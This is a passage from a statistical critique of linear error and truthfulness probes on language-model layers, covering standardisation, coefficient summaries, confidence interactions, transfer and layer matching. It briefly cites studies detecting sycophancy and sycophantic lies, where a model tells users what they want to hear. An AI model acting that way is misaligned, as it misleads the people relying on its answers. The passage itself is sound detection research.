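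Fitting on raw inputs and multiplying the coefficients by the inputs' standard deviations afterwards works for the wage model, which has almost no penalty. It doesn't work with a serious penalty, because the penalty acts on the coefficients in the units used for the fit. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) gives formulas that show this for linear regression with uncorrelated inputs. In that setting, an L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each input's covariance with the target and sets the coefficient to zero if nothing remains.

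Suppose two inputs each move the target by 0.5 per standard deviation, but one has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other has a standard deviation of 1. Their covariances with the target are 0.05 and 0.5. If the penalty subtracts 0.1, the first input gets a coefficient of zero and the second gets 0.4. If we standardise first, both covariances are 0.5 and both inputs get 0.4. Multiplying by the standard deviation afterwards can't restore a coefficient that the penalty has removed. Larsson and Wallin found a similar effect in real data. On one dataset, the five inputs with the largest coefficients after standardisation all got zero when they divided each input by its maximum absolute value instead.

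The trajectory features of Eusebi and colleagues avoid part of the problem, because doubling every update leaves them unchanged. But they still vary by different amounts. A cosine can't exceed 1, while the relative update magnitude of an unusually large update may be 3 or more. The paper's appendix on fitting lists the solver, the class weighting, the stopping rule and the 64 penalties, but not whether the inputs were standardised. Standardised values appear only in a plot that compares two answers. If the inputs were raw, the published family shares compare coefficients on different scales, and the direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. A feature that varies little needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, which raises its coefficient mass, but the penalty is also more likely to eliminate it.

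Standardised coefficients are harder to compare across datasets because they depend on each feature's standard deviation, which can vary between datasets. A feature with a raw coefficient of 2 has a standardised coefficient of 0.2 where its standard deviation is 0.1 and 0.6 where it is 0.3. A family's share can therefore differ between datasets even if the raw coefficients are the same.

### Sums, means, signs and medians

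The four families of Eusebi and colleagues differ in size. If every coefficient were equally large, the family shares would be:

| Family | Features | Share of the sum | Share of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth distribution | 2 | 18% | 25% |
| Local shape | 3 | 27% | 25% |
| Relation to endpoint | 5 | 45% | 25% |
| Efficiency | 1 | 9% | 25% |

A 45% share for the endpoint family therefore doesn't indicate special importance, but a 20% share for efficiency would be more than twice what its size implies. These baselines also depend on whether duplicate features are counted. Two of the endpoint features are identical, and dropping one changes the first column of shares to 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%.

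Averaging coefficients within families removes the advantage of size but penalises families with redundant features. If a family consists of two identical features and an L1 penalty puts a weight of 1 on one and 0 on the other, the sum is 1 and the mean is 0.5. The sum better measures how much the probe relies on the family, while the mean better measures how much it relies on a typical member. Readers need to know the number of features in the family to interpret either figure.

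Depth bins have the same problem on a smaller scale. If 32 layers are split into ten equal depth bins, the bins ending at depths 0.5 and 1 have four layers each and the other eight have three. With equal coefficients, the last bin would get 12.5% of the mass and the one before it 9.4%, so a small rise at the output can come entirely from the extra layer.

Absolute values discard the direction of an effect. In the four-layer example, the coefficients at layer 4 are 0.9 and −0.5, so a large final update raises the estimated probability of error and an efficient path lowers it. The mass of 1.4 is the sum of their absolute values. Adding the signed coefficients would give 0.4, which has no useful meaning because the sign of a coefficient depends on how the feature is defined. For example, curvature is 1 minus the consecutive cosine, so after standardisation one is the negative of the other. Weights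 of 0.5 on the cosine and −0.5 on curvature therefore act together like a weight of 1 on the cosine, but their signed sum is zero.

Signed sums make sense for a single feature over several layers. Suppose update-state alignment has a coefficient of 1.0 at layer 19 and −0.9 at layer 20. The mass (the sum of absolute values) is 1.9, but if alignment rises by one standard deviation at both layers, the log-odds change by only 0.1. The probe uses the difference between the two layers, but the mass makes this look like a strong effect of alignment around layer 19.

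The choice between a sum and a median matters most when many coefficients are zero, as they are after a fit with a strong L1 penalty. For example, a bin of five layers with coefficients of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2 has a sum of 2 and a median of 0, while a bin with 0.2 at every layer has a sum of 1 and a median of 0.2. Eusebi and colleagues show medians in their coefficient maps, so the second bin would be visible and the first would be blank. They also divide each map by the 95th percentile of the coefficient sizes for that dataset, so the same colour can correspond to different coefficients on different datasets.

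Sums can also mislead in the opposite way, by letting many small weights outweigh a few large ones. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained linear probes on several layers at once to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Most of the weights were near zero, and a few were very large. In such a probe, 4,000 weights of 0.001 would add up to 4, twice the weight of a single outlier at 2, though the small weights may be mostly noise. *A Few Bad Neurons* selected the top neurons from all layers together, which keeps the outliers and ignores the rest.

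The penalty affects all of these summaries, because L1 concentrates the weights and L2 spreads them out. Dalvi and colleagues could make little use of accuracy in choosing the mixture of L1 and L2, because on English part-of-speech tagging, raising the L2 strength from zero to ten times the value they used changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. Dividing by the total mass corrects for a penalty that shrinks all coefficients by the same factor, but not for one that concentrates them. Two probes trained with different penalties can therefore have different profiles for reasons unrelated to the language models.

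### Coefficients that depend on confidence

When the probe includes an interaction between a feature and the model's confidence, the feature's effect depends on that confidence. If the feature's value is x and the confidence is p, its two terms in the log-odds are w·x and v·p·x, which add up to (w + p·v)·x. Its effective coefficient is therefore w + p·v.

Suppose w = 2 and v = −2. The mass is 4, but the effective coefficient is 2 − 1.94 = 0.06 at a confidence of 0.97, so the feature hardly matters there. At a confidence of 0.5, the effective coefficient is 1. If v were +2, the mass would still be 4, but the effective coefficient at 0.97 would be 3.94. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) notes that importance scores based on single coefficients become less useful when an input appears in several terms.

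The direct effect, w, is easy to misread as the feature's average effect. *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* (Wurm and Reitan, 2025) collects examples of this mistake from statistics textbooks. In a model with an interaction, w is the feature's effect when the other variable is zero. Here the other variable is MSP, which can't be zero because the highest probability among four options is at least 0.25, so the direct effect in an error probe describes a situation that never occurs. *A perspective on interaction effects in genetic association studies* (Aschard, 2016) discusses the same difficulty for genes and environmental exposures, and shows how shifting or rescaling the variables changes the split between main effect and interaction.

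The feature with w = 2 and v = −2 illustrates how much it can change. Assume the feature is standardised, and that MSP has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.15 and is independent of the feature. Four ways of coding the interaction give these coefficients:

| How confidence enters the product | Direct effect | Interaction | Direct share of the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP as it is | 2 | −2 | 50% |
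| MSP as it is, then the product divided by its own standard deviation | 2 | −1.63 | 55% |
| MSP minus its mean | 0.4 | −2 | 17% |
| MSP minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation | 0.4 | −0.3 | 57% |

All four describe the same probe and give an effective coefficient of 0.06 at a confidence of 0.97, but the direct share ranges from 17% to 57%, and the total mass from 4 to 0.7.

Wurm and Reitan show that centring makes no difference to the results of ordinary regression, as long as they are interpreted properly. Refitting a penalised probe under each coding, however, would generally produce different probes, because the penalty on those coefficients differs between the rows. Larsson and Wallin simulated a regression with an L1 penalty in which one of two interacting variables was binary. Dividing the product by its own standard deviation, a common practice, generally shrank the interaction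 too much, while dividing it by the product of the two variables' scales gave the right estimate. MSP is not binary, so the result may not carry over exactly, but applying step 1 of the procedure to every column also divides the product by its own standard deviation.

The average of |w + p·v| over the dataset's questions is a more robust summary because it depends only on the effective coefficients. When p averages 0.8, this summary is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 for w = 2 and v = −2, and 2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 for w = 2 and v = 2. The ordinary mass, |w| + |v|, is 4 in both cases.

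### Confidence inside the trajectory features

The probe of Eusebi and colleagues has no separate column for MSP, but the last-layer interaction column for cumulative path fraction is a copy of it. The formulas imply three more copies. One is the last-layer interaction column for direction to final. The running state at the last layer is the endpoint, so direction to final is 1 for every question and its interaction column equals the model's confidence.

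The other two copies are at the first layer. There, the consecutive cosine is 1 by convention, and cumulative coherence is 1 because a one-step path is as long as the distance it covers. All this follows from the formulas and is not a finding of the paper.

Each of the four families therefore contains one copy of MSP. Two of the copies are at the first layer and two are at the last. If the total coefficient on confidence has to be −4, an L2 penalty is smallest when each copy gets −1. That adds 1 to the mass of every family and 2 to the mass at each end of the network, though this mass is unrelated to the path. An L1 penalty is the same whether the −4 is split evenly or placed on one copy, so the whole 4 could appear in any one family.

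The matching direct columns should get no weight, because a column that is always 1 does the same job as the constant b, which is normally not penalized. A copy of MSP would therefore show up as a feature that matters only through its interaction, at the very start or end of the network. Eusebi and colleagues report something similar for Qwen2.5-14B on CosmosQA, where the endpoint features near the output predict error "only when weighted by confidence". Direction to final is probably close to 1 for several layers before the last, so part of this pattern may just reflect confidence. Confidence can't explain all of it, because update to final shows the same pattern and is not constant at the last layer.

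Everything here assumes that the features are multiplied by MSP before they are standardised. In the reverse order, subtracting the mean would turn a constant column into zeros, which would stay zero when multiplied by MSP, so the probe would have no copy of MSP. The results for DeepSeek-67B on CosmosQA suggest that it did have one, because the full probe does about as well as MSP while the trajectory features alone do worse, with an AURC of 1.78. Giving MSP its own column and dropping the constant ones would be cleaner, because the weight on confidence would then not count towards any family.

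### How the mass divides between direct effects and interactions

Eusebi and colleagues add up the mass for each of their nine models over all five datasets. Direct effects and interactions have roughly equal mass overall, though this varies somewhat by model. Depth distribution is the only family whose mass is mainly on direct effects, while the other three are more evenly split.

The coefficients can split about evenly between direct and interaction effects even when none of the error signal depends on the model's confidence. Suppose a feature has an effect of 1 at every level of confidence, and MSP is 0.9 on every question. Any direct coefficient w and interaction coefficient v with w + 0.9v = 1 then fit the data equally well. The L2 penalty is smallest at w = 0.55 and v = 0.50, which puts 53% of the mass on the direct effect. Real MSP values vary, which helps separate the two effects,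 but in a confident model most of them are close to 1. A pure L1 penalty is smallest at w = 1 and v = 0, so the split depends partly on which of the 64 penalties did best in validation.

The exception is more interesting than the overall balance, because this sharing of weight would affect every family. The link between update size and error may really depend less on confidence than the other links do, but the coding of MSP also affects the split. A feature with w = 1 and v = −0.6 has most of its mass on the direct effect. Centring MSP at 0.8 reduces the direct effect to 0.52 and leaves the interaction at −0.6, so the interaction then has the larger share. If the two coefficients have the same sign, centring increases the direct share instead. Absolute masses leave out the signs, so they don't show which case applies.

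### Contributions on particular questions

Coefficients describe the probe in general. To explain why the probe gives one answer a higher error score than another, one multiplies each coefficient by the difference in the feature's value between the two questions. If both answers have the same MSP, the products

(w + p·v) × (value on question A − value on question B)

add up exactly to the difference in log-odds. They also don't depend on the units, because standardising a feature multiplies its coefficient and divides the difference by the same number. (The units can still affect which features survive the penalty.)

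Eusebi and colleagues use this method on pairs of answers that MSP can't separate. They take the 30% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers with the highest confidence and match each error that the probe flagged with a correct answer that it didn't flag. The two MSP values must be within 0.02 of each other. They keep the 100 pairs with the largest gaps in estimated error probability and average the absolute contributions over those pairs for each feature and depth.

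Selecting pairs that the probe got right with the widest gap guarantees that some contributions will be large. The map therefore describes the probe's clearest successes, which may differ from its typical decisions. Even a probe trained on shuffled labels would classify some errors and some correct answers correctly by luck, and its map would show large contributions wherever its coefficients happened to be large.

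Averaging absolute values can also rank a less useful feature above a more useful one. Suppose a feature has an effective coefficient of 0.5 and is one unit higher for the error in half of the pairs and one unit lower in the other half. Its average absolute contribution is 0.5, but its average signed contribution is zero, so it doesn't separate errors from correct answers overall. Another feature with the same coefficient is 0.6 units higher for the error in every pair. This feature does separate them, but it scores only 0.3 on the absolute map. For randomly chosen pairs, absolute contributions add almost no information to the coefficients. If a standardised feature follows a bell curve, its average absolute difference between two questions is 1.13, so the map shows the effective coefficients multiplied by 1.13.

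Signed averages are more informative because they combine the weight the probe gives a feature with how much the feature differs between errors and correct answers. Antverg and Belinkov use only the difference, without a probe. For a property with two values, they rank neurons by the difference between their average activations under each value. A feature that corrects for noise in another feature can have a large coefficient but the same average for errors and correct answers, in which case its signed contribution is zero.

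Linear regression has an exact version of this idea. Pratt's index, which Aschard recommends for comparing main effects with interactions, multiplies each input's standardised coefficient by its correlation with the target. An input with a coefficient of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.4 scores 0.2. The scores of all inputs add up to the proportion of variance that the regression explains, so a family's total is its share of that explained variance. Critics of the index object that some scores can be negative. Logistic regression has no equally exact decomposition, but averaging signed contributions over all errors and all correct answers, rather than over the 100 most striking pairs, is a similar approach and takes no more computation than the coefficient mass.

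## How the decomposition differs between datasets and models

Eusebi and colleagues map the coefficients feature by feature for only two of their 45 probes, the Qwen2.5-14B probes for HaluSum (choosing a summary) and CosmosQA (reading comprehension).

### One model on two datasets

On HaluSum, most of the weight lies in the last quarter of the network. On CosmosQA it is spread over all depths, and the strongest cell (one feature in one depth bin) is near the middle. These are the main direct effects:

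| Dataset | Feature | Depth | Sign | Estimated risk of error rises when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluSum | Relative update magnitude | Last quarter | + | the update is large |
| | Consecutive cosine | Last quarter | + | successive updates point the same way |
| | Cumulative path fraction | Last quarter | + | little of the path remains |
| | Update-state alignment | Last quarter | − | the update opposes the running state |
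| | Cumulative coherence | Last quarter | − | the path so far has been winding |
| | Direction to final | 0.5–0.6 | − | the running state doesn't yet point towards the endpoint |
| CosmosQA | Orthogonal mass fraction | 0.5–0.6 | + | the update goes sideways relative to the endpoint |

Eusebi and colleagues describe the CosmosQA coefficients as smaller, but readers can't check this on the maps because each map is scaled to its own dataset. Even the unscaled coefficients would be hard to compare, since each probe has its own penalty and a stronger penalty shrinks all the coefficients.

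The two probes also differ greatly in how much they improve on MSP. On HaluSum, the AURC falls from 26.12 with MSP to 9.87 with the full probe, and the trajectory features reach 9.87 even without MSP. On CosmosQA, MSP alone has an AURC of 2.40, the trajectory features alone do worse at 2.56, and the full probe gets 2.24. A probe whose features add little signal will tend to have small, scattered weights whatever the errors look like. The paper's conclusion that CosmosQA errors drift sideways in the middle of the network therefore rests on the brightest cell of a probe that improves on MSP by 0.16 points. HaluDial, where the same model's probe gains 3.94 points, would have made a better comparison.

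### Whether HaluSum errors commit early

Eusebi and colleagues describe the HaluSum errors as developing in two stages. First, the path settles on its endpoint too early, in the first half of the network. Then a late update that is too large diverges from the running state.

The coefficients fit the second part fairly well, since large late updates and updates against the running state both raise the estimated risk. The weight on cumulative path fraction suggests where the large update occurs. Suppose two four-step paths have step lengths 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 3. The long step has a relative update magnitude of 2 in both, but after layer 3 the first path has covered 5/6 of its length and the second only half. A positive weight on path fraction at layer 3 therefore gives the first path the higher error score, so the signs fit a large update shortly before the end better than one in the last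 layer.

The weight on direction to final at depth 0.5 to 0.6 is negative, which is the wrong sign for the first part. It means that a running state that already points towards its endpoint halfway through the network lowers the estimated risk. Eusebi and colleagues say this themselves, one sentence before they attribute the errors to premature commitment.

Their account could still be right. The map shows direct effects, and an interaction of the opposite sign could reverse the effect for confident answers. For example, with a direct effect of −1 and an interaction of 1.5, the effective coefficient at a confidence of 0.95 is +0.43. Early alignment could also be more common among errors overall but still get a negative weight when the other features are held fixed. Comparing the average alignment of errors and correct answers at each depth would settle this without relying on the coefficients.

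The paper's best evidence for early commitment comes from a different dataset, MMLU. Eusebi and colleagues compare two of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, one right and one wrong, both with an MSP of about 0.97. In the first 30% of the network, the wrong answer's path already points towards its endpoint, about three standard deviations more than is usual at those layers, while the right answer's path doesn't. But this is one pair, and the wrong answer differs from HaluSum errors in other respects. Its path is unusually straight between depths 0.55 and 0.85, whereas on HaluSum a straight path late in the network lowers the estimated risk.

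### Pairs with equal confidence

The two maps for Llama-3.2-3B show absolute contributions averaged over 100 confidence-matched pairs that the probe got right, so they leave out the errors it missed. The maps share a colour scale, so cell strengths are comparable between them.

On both HaluSum and HaluDial, the contributions come mainly from the second half of the network, and relative update magnitude contributes most. It starts to matter at a depth of about 0.5 on HaluSum but only close to the output on HaluDial. HaluSum also has strong contributions from update-state alignment near the output. HaluDial has strong contributions at depths of 0.7 to 0.85 from update to final and signed final support, which are two names for the same quantity and so count as one finding.

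Late update size and update-state alignment stand out on HaluSum for both Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.2-3B. This is the closest the paper comes to replicating single features across models, but the comparison is loose because one map shows coefficients and the other shows absolute contributions, which have no sign. The Llama features also miss much of the signal on HaluSum, with an AURC of 34.4 against 23.1 for the full-activation probe.

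### Error directions in raw activations

Eusebi and colleagues conclude that error signatures depend on the task, in line with *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). That paper fits correctness probes on seven datasets: Natural Questions and SimpleQA (general knowledge), TriviaQA and SQuAD (questions with a passage to read), BioASQ (biology), and SVAMP and GSM8K (arithmetic and word problems). Each probe uses activations from a single layer. In the main results, these come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, at the token that ends the answer. The experiment can therefore show that the signal's direction within a layer changes with the task, but not whether the signal moves to another layer.

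The cosine between two datasets' probe coefficients was below 0.5 for most pairs, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Azizian and colleagues also fitted probes with an L1 penalty, which predicted about as well, and compared which dimensions had non-zero coefficients. These sets of dimensions overlapped by less than 15% for most pairs, but by more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Probes with a higher cosine also transferred better to each other's datasets. The correlation was 0.59, so the cosine accounts for about a third of the variation in how much AUROC a probe loses when transferred.

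If each probe keeps 10% of the 3,584 dimensions, two unrelated probes will share about 10% of their dimensions by chance, which is one baseline for judging an overlap of 15%. Another is the overlap between two probes fitted to different samples of the *same* dataset, which may be far below 100% because an L1 penalty selects almost arbitrarily among correlated dimensions. If two such probes on TriviaQA shared only 35%, TriviaQA and Natural Questions would overlap about as much as any two fits can, and even 15% would be a substantial share of the maximum. An overlap of 15% would be low if they shared 90%. Azizian and colleagues average their results over five runs but don't report the overlap between runs on one dataset, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the difference comes from the task.

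Cosines need the same check, and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) includes one for probes that detect moral categories. It resampled the training data 200 times, refitted the probes and compared each direction with the one from the full data. The average cosine was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers and above 0.80 in later ones. Resampled datasets share many examples, so probes trained on fully independent samples would probably agree less. If error probes behave similarly, the cosine of 0.7 between TriviaQA and Natural Questions may be close to the highest that sampling noise allows.

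The direction also depends on how a researcher extracts it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied types of failure in medical answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, directions computed by contrasting groups of answers had an average cosine of 0.82 with each other, compared with 0.23 to 0.54 for probe weights. Both methods classified the failures about equally well, at 51.5% and 51.2% (chance is about a third).

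### Two directions can differ and still agree

The ordinary cosine weights all dimensions equally, although activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose two probes on two uncorrelated inputs have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that their scores tend to move in opposite directions. But if the first input has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the first accounts for most of the variance in both scores. Weighting each product by the input's variance gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, which is the correlation between the two scores.

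In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used this weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine, to respond to Azizian and colleagues. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of several kinds, and lies from honest answers. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Computing the weighted cosine requires activations from the new dataset but not labels. Most of these probes classify statements the model didn't write, so the 98% may not hold for a model's own errors.

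*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports results that show another limit of the ordinary cosine. The probes were trained to predict the outcome of a model's check on its own answer. One trained on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, scored an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on TriviaQA itself. The TriviaQA probe scored only 0.587 on MNLI, where the MNLI probe scored 0.868. The ordinary cosine between two probes is the same in both directions, so it can't reflect this asymmetry, but the weighted cosine can because it depends on which dataset supplies the variances.

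Ying and colleagues also argue that poor transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a direction that works for both. Their probes for factual and other kinds of truth mostly failed on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to match the user's belief (AUROC about 0.55), but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets did only slightly worse than seven separate probes. But adding up the seven probes' coefficients worked about as well, and they took this as a sign that the directions are unrelated. A sum of unrelated directions and a shared direction can both do well on the datasets used to find them, so a dataset left out of training is a better test of whether a direction is shared.

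### Transfer to new datasets

When Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh, performance dropped substantially whichever dataset they held out. A more flexible probe made of 16 small neural networks did no better. Probes trained on a single dataset transferred among the three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but transferred poorly between those sets and the biology and mathematics ones.

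Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) got much better results from joint training in *The Confidence Manifold*. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 per model on three other datasets. When they trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one left out, the averages rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models but stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 for the three GPT-2 models.

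Part of the gap between the two papers may come from the number of dimensions. Cho and colleagues first reduced the activations to five dimensions, which alone raised the transfer from TruthfulQA by 10 to 14 points for Qwen2-7B. The task also differs, because their probes classify right and wrong answers that the dataset supplies, while those of Azizian and colleagues classify what the model wrote. On CommonsenseQA, Cho and colleagues' detector for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. Their figures are therefore better evidence of whether a model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones than of how well probes predict its errors.

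Cho and colleagues found that the TruthfulQA probe for Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.18 on HaluEval, far below chance. Reversing its sign would give 0.82, so the probe's output was strongly but inversely related to correctness. The cosine they report between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions is only 0.08 in absolute value, which by itself would suggest no relation.

Probes can perform worse even when moved between similar datasets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) trained probes for hallucinations (false or unsupported answers) on two sets of financial questions. Moving a probe from one set to the other lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16 in all three model families, and the moved probe usually did worse than signals from the model's own output. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained a linear probe on two of three datasets and tested it on the third, using Gemma 3 12B.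 It scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far probes beat always guessing the more common label. On a new dataset, Llama's probes kept 81% of that margin, while Gemma's and Qwen's on average did worse than always guessing the more common label. A transfer result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

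In preliminary experiments, Eusebi and colleagues left one dataset out of the training, and their probe beat MSP on only some pairs of model and dataset, which they don't name. The probe's features don't depend on the network's coordinates, so the coordinates can't be the only obstacle to transfer. The relation between the shape of a path and error seems to change with the task, as the maps for HaluSum and CosmosQA suggest. But a change in how common errors are, or in how confident the model is when it makes them, could also hurt a transferred probe.

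### The best layer in different models

Joint coefficients from different models are scarce, but many papers report which layer gives the best single-layer probe. Cho and colleagues did this for 11 models on TruthfulQA. The best layer was the last one in all three GPT-2 models. In the eight larger models, it lay at 56%, 61%, 62%, 46%, 75%, 75%, 53% and 69% of the depth, from the smallest model to the largest. The best layer does not move earlier with size among these eight, so the shift toward earlier layers that Cho and colleagues describe in larger models is a single jump between GPT-2 and the rest. The GPT-2 models are also the only ones without instruction tuning, so the effects of size and training can't be separated.

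The model family seems to matter more than size. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the best layers on three natural-language datasets again came later in Qwen than in Llama. Several other papers allow the same comparison:

| Source | Best layers in Llama-3.1-8B (of 32) | Best layers in a Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* | 12–14 | 18 of 28 |
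| Cho and colleagues | 16 | 20 of 28 |
| *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* | 14–17 | 19–25 |
| *Confidently Wrong* | 16 | two thirds of the depth |
| *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* | 15–17 | 5, 9 and 24 of 28 |

Llama-3.1-8B peaks near or slightly before the middle in every row, across quite different datasets and labels. Qwen usually peaks later, but in the medical study it peaked early for two of the three types of failure.

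Other studies place the best layer of the same model at different depths. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) puts it at 9% of the depth for the smallest GPT-2 model, while Cho and colleagues put it at the end, but the two studies read activations at different token positions. For Llama-3.3-70B, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found the peak at 40% to 45% of the depth on short-answer questions. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that AUROC for the same model kept rising on HaluBench, from 0.793 at 40% of the depth to 0.898 at 85%, an increase too large to dismiss as noise around a flat peak.

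A shift of two or three layers in the best layer between datasets means little, because many peaks are flat. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, moving two layers away from the selected one typically lowered the AUC of its main detectors by half a point. On a synthetic dataset in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable*, the AUROC reached 1.000 at several late layers, so the choice of a best layer was arbitrary.

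### Blocks of layers with similar probes

Cho and colleagues also compared the probe weights from different layers of the same model. Averaged over models, the similarities formed three blocks. Probes from the first 30% of the layers had a mean similarity of only 0.18 to later ones. Between 30% and 70% of the depth, the direction gradually rotated, and the mean similarity within the block was 0.58. In the last 30%, it was 0.81.

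They conclude that the signal becomes linearly available only in the last block, but six of the eight larger models have their best layer less than 70% of the way through the network. It is safer to conclude that the direction changes little in the last block. In a joint probe on raw activations, late layers that share a direction can exchange weight with little effect on the predictions, so the exact layer that gets the weight is less informative there than in the middle of the network.

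A probe trained on one model rarely works well on another. Cho and colleagues applied a GPT-2 probe to GPT-2-Medium and got an AUROC of 0.59, against 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium itself. The reverse transfer gave 0.50, and transfers between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave 0.44 to 0.48. Such results would be expected if separately trained models use different coordinates. Probes can transfer better between models that share an origin. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful prompts kept similar accuracy on later versions of the same base model.

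Another cross-model test is to pass one model's answers through a second model and probe the second. Mrykhin and Malykh did this with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on TriviaQA. The best detector was usually the largest model, Qwen3-32B, even for answers written by smaller models. Much of the signal must therefore be recoverable from the text of the question and answer. A large coefficient on, for example, layer 20 of the answering model may reflect something that another model also computes when it reads the same text, so it doesn't necessarily show where the error arose.

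### Matching layers by relative depth

Comparing coefficient maps between models requires deciding which layers correspond. Eusebi and colleagues match layers by relative depth, so layer 16 of 32 corresponds to layer 40 of 80. This assumes that a deeper network goes through the same stages in the same order, and that each stage takes up the same fraction of its layers.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides the best support for matching layers across models by relative depth. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models and, at each layer, identified the ten other texts whose activations were most similar to those of each text. Layers at similar relative depths tended to agree on these neighbours, and the pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. But they describe the sequence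 of layers as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each model, which allows for uneven stretching. In their opening example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, at 31% of the model's depth, shares seven of ten neighbours with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at 48%.

For error probes, the evidence conflicts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* found that peaks followed relative depth in models with 32, 40 and 80 layers. Mrykhin and Malykh found that distance from the output was steadier. When they probed Qwen3 models before the answer was generated, the median best layers were these:

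| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 53 | 0.83 | 11 |

If the signal appears a fixed number of layers before the output, a map drawn by relative depth will show it later in deeper models, and a reader may mistake this for a difference in how the models fail. The evidence for a fixed distance is thin, however, because it comes from three models in one family. Layers at the same relative depth may also contribute different amounts in different models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the later layers' contributions stayed more stable in Qwen 3 than in Llama models, and update size is among the features that Eusebi and colleagues measure.

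### Family shares and single cells

Family shares add up the mass over all depths, so they don't require matching layers between models. Eusebi and colleagues aggregate the shares over the five datasets for each model and report that the pattern is stable across datasets. The probes for DeepSeek-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have a smaller share of their mass on depth distribution than the other models' probes.

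Direct effects together have a larger share in Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B. These are all but DeepSeek-67B of the five largest models, so the share may rise with size. Model confidence could also explain the larger share, since the split depends more on the penalty when a model's MSP is close to 1 on most questions.

The stability of the family shares is weak evidence of a real pattern, since large groups of coefficients have stable shares even when the coefficients are random. A probe on a 48-layer model has 960 inputs, excluding the duplicate feature, and 40% of them belong to the endpoint family. If the sizes of all 960 coefficients are random draws from one exponential distribution, the endpoint family's share will usually fall between 37% and 43%, whatever the model. If the penalty leaves only 50 nonzero coefficients, placed at random, the range widens to about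 20% to 60%. A family share is therefore informative when it differs from the share implied by the family's size in several models.

The aggregation can also hide differences. If Eusebi and colleagues added up the masses without first dividing by each dataset's total, the datasets with the largest coefficients would count most. HaluSum could then dominate the bars and hide quite different shares for CosmosQA.

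Single cells don't have such averaging to stabilize them. For Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest cell moves from late update features on HaluSum to a mid-depth endpoint feature on CosmosQA. For Llama-3.2-3B, relative update magnitude is important at different depths on HaluSum and HaluDial. These changes may reflect the tasks, but cells might also differ between two fits to the same dataset. Eusebi and colleagues used one random seed for all their splits and fits, so the published maps can't show how much a cell would change on a second split.

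## Why correlated layers make the coefficients unstable

Two fits to the same dataset can put their largest coefficients on different layers and still make nearly the same predictions. This happens when the inputs are correlated. An error probe's inputs are correlated because neighbouring layers contain nearly the same information and several trajectory features are the same measurement in a different form.

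### How similar neighbouring layers are

Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, which already contains all the earlier updates. If the updates are equally large and uncorrelated, each dimension is the sum of 20 updates after layer 20, and of the same 20 plus one more after layer 21. Its values at the two layers then have a correlation of √(20/21), or about 0.98, across questions.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how similar the states are at every pair of layers in 16 language models. They summarise the result as an "effective depth", which equals 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs, including each layer paired with itself (a similarity of 1). If a model's L layers made uncorrelated updates of equal size, its effective depth would be 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. The models with 7 billion or more parameters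 had effective depths between 1.15 and 2.30, although they have 32 to 64 layers. Llama-3.1-8B had an effective depth of about 1.5, so two randomly chosen layers have a similarity of roughly 0.7 on average.

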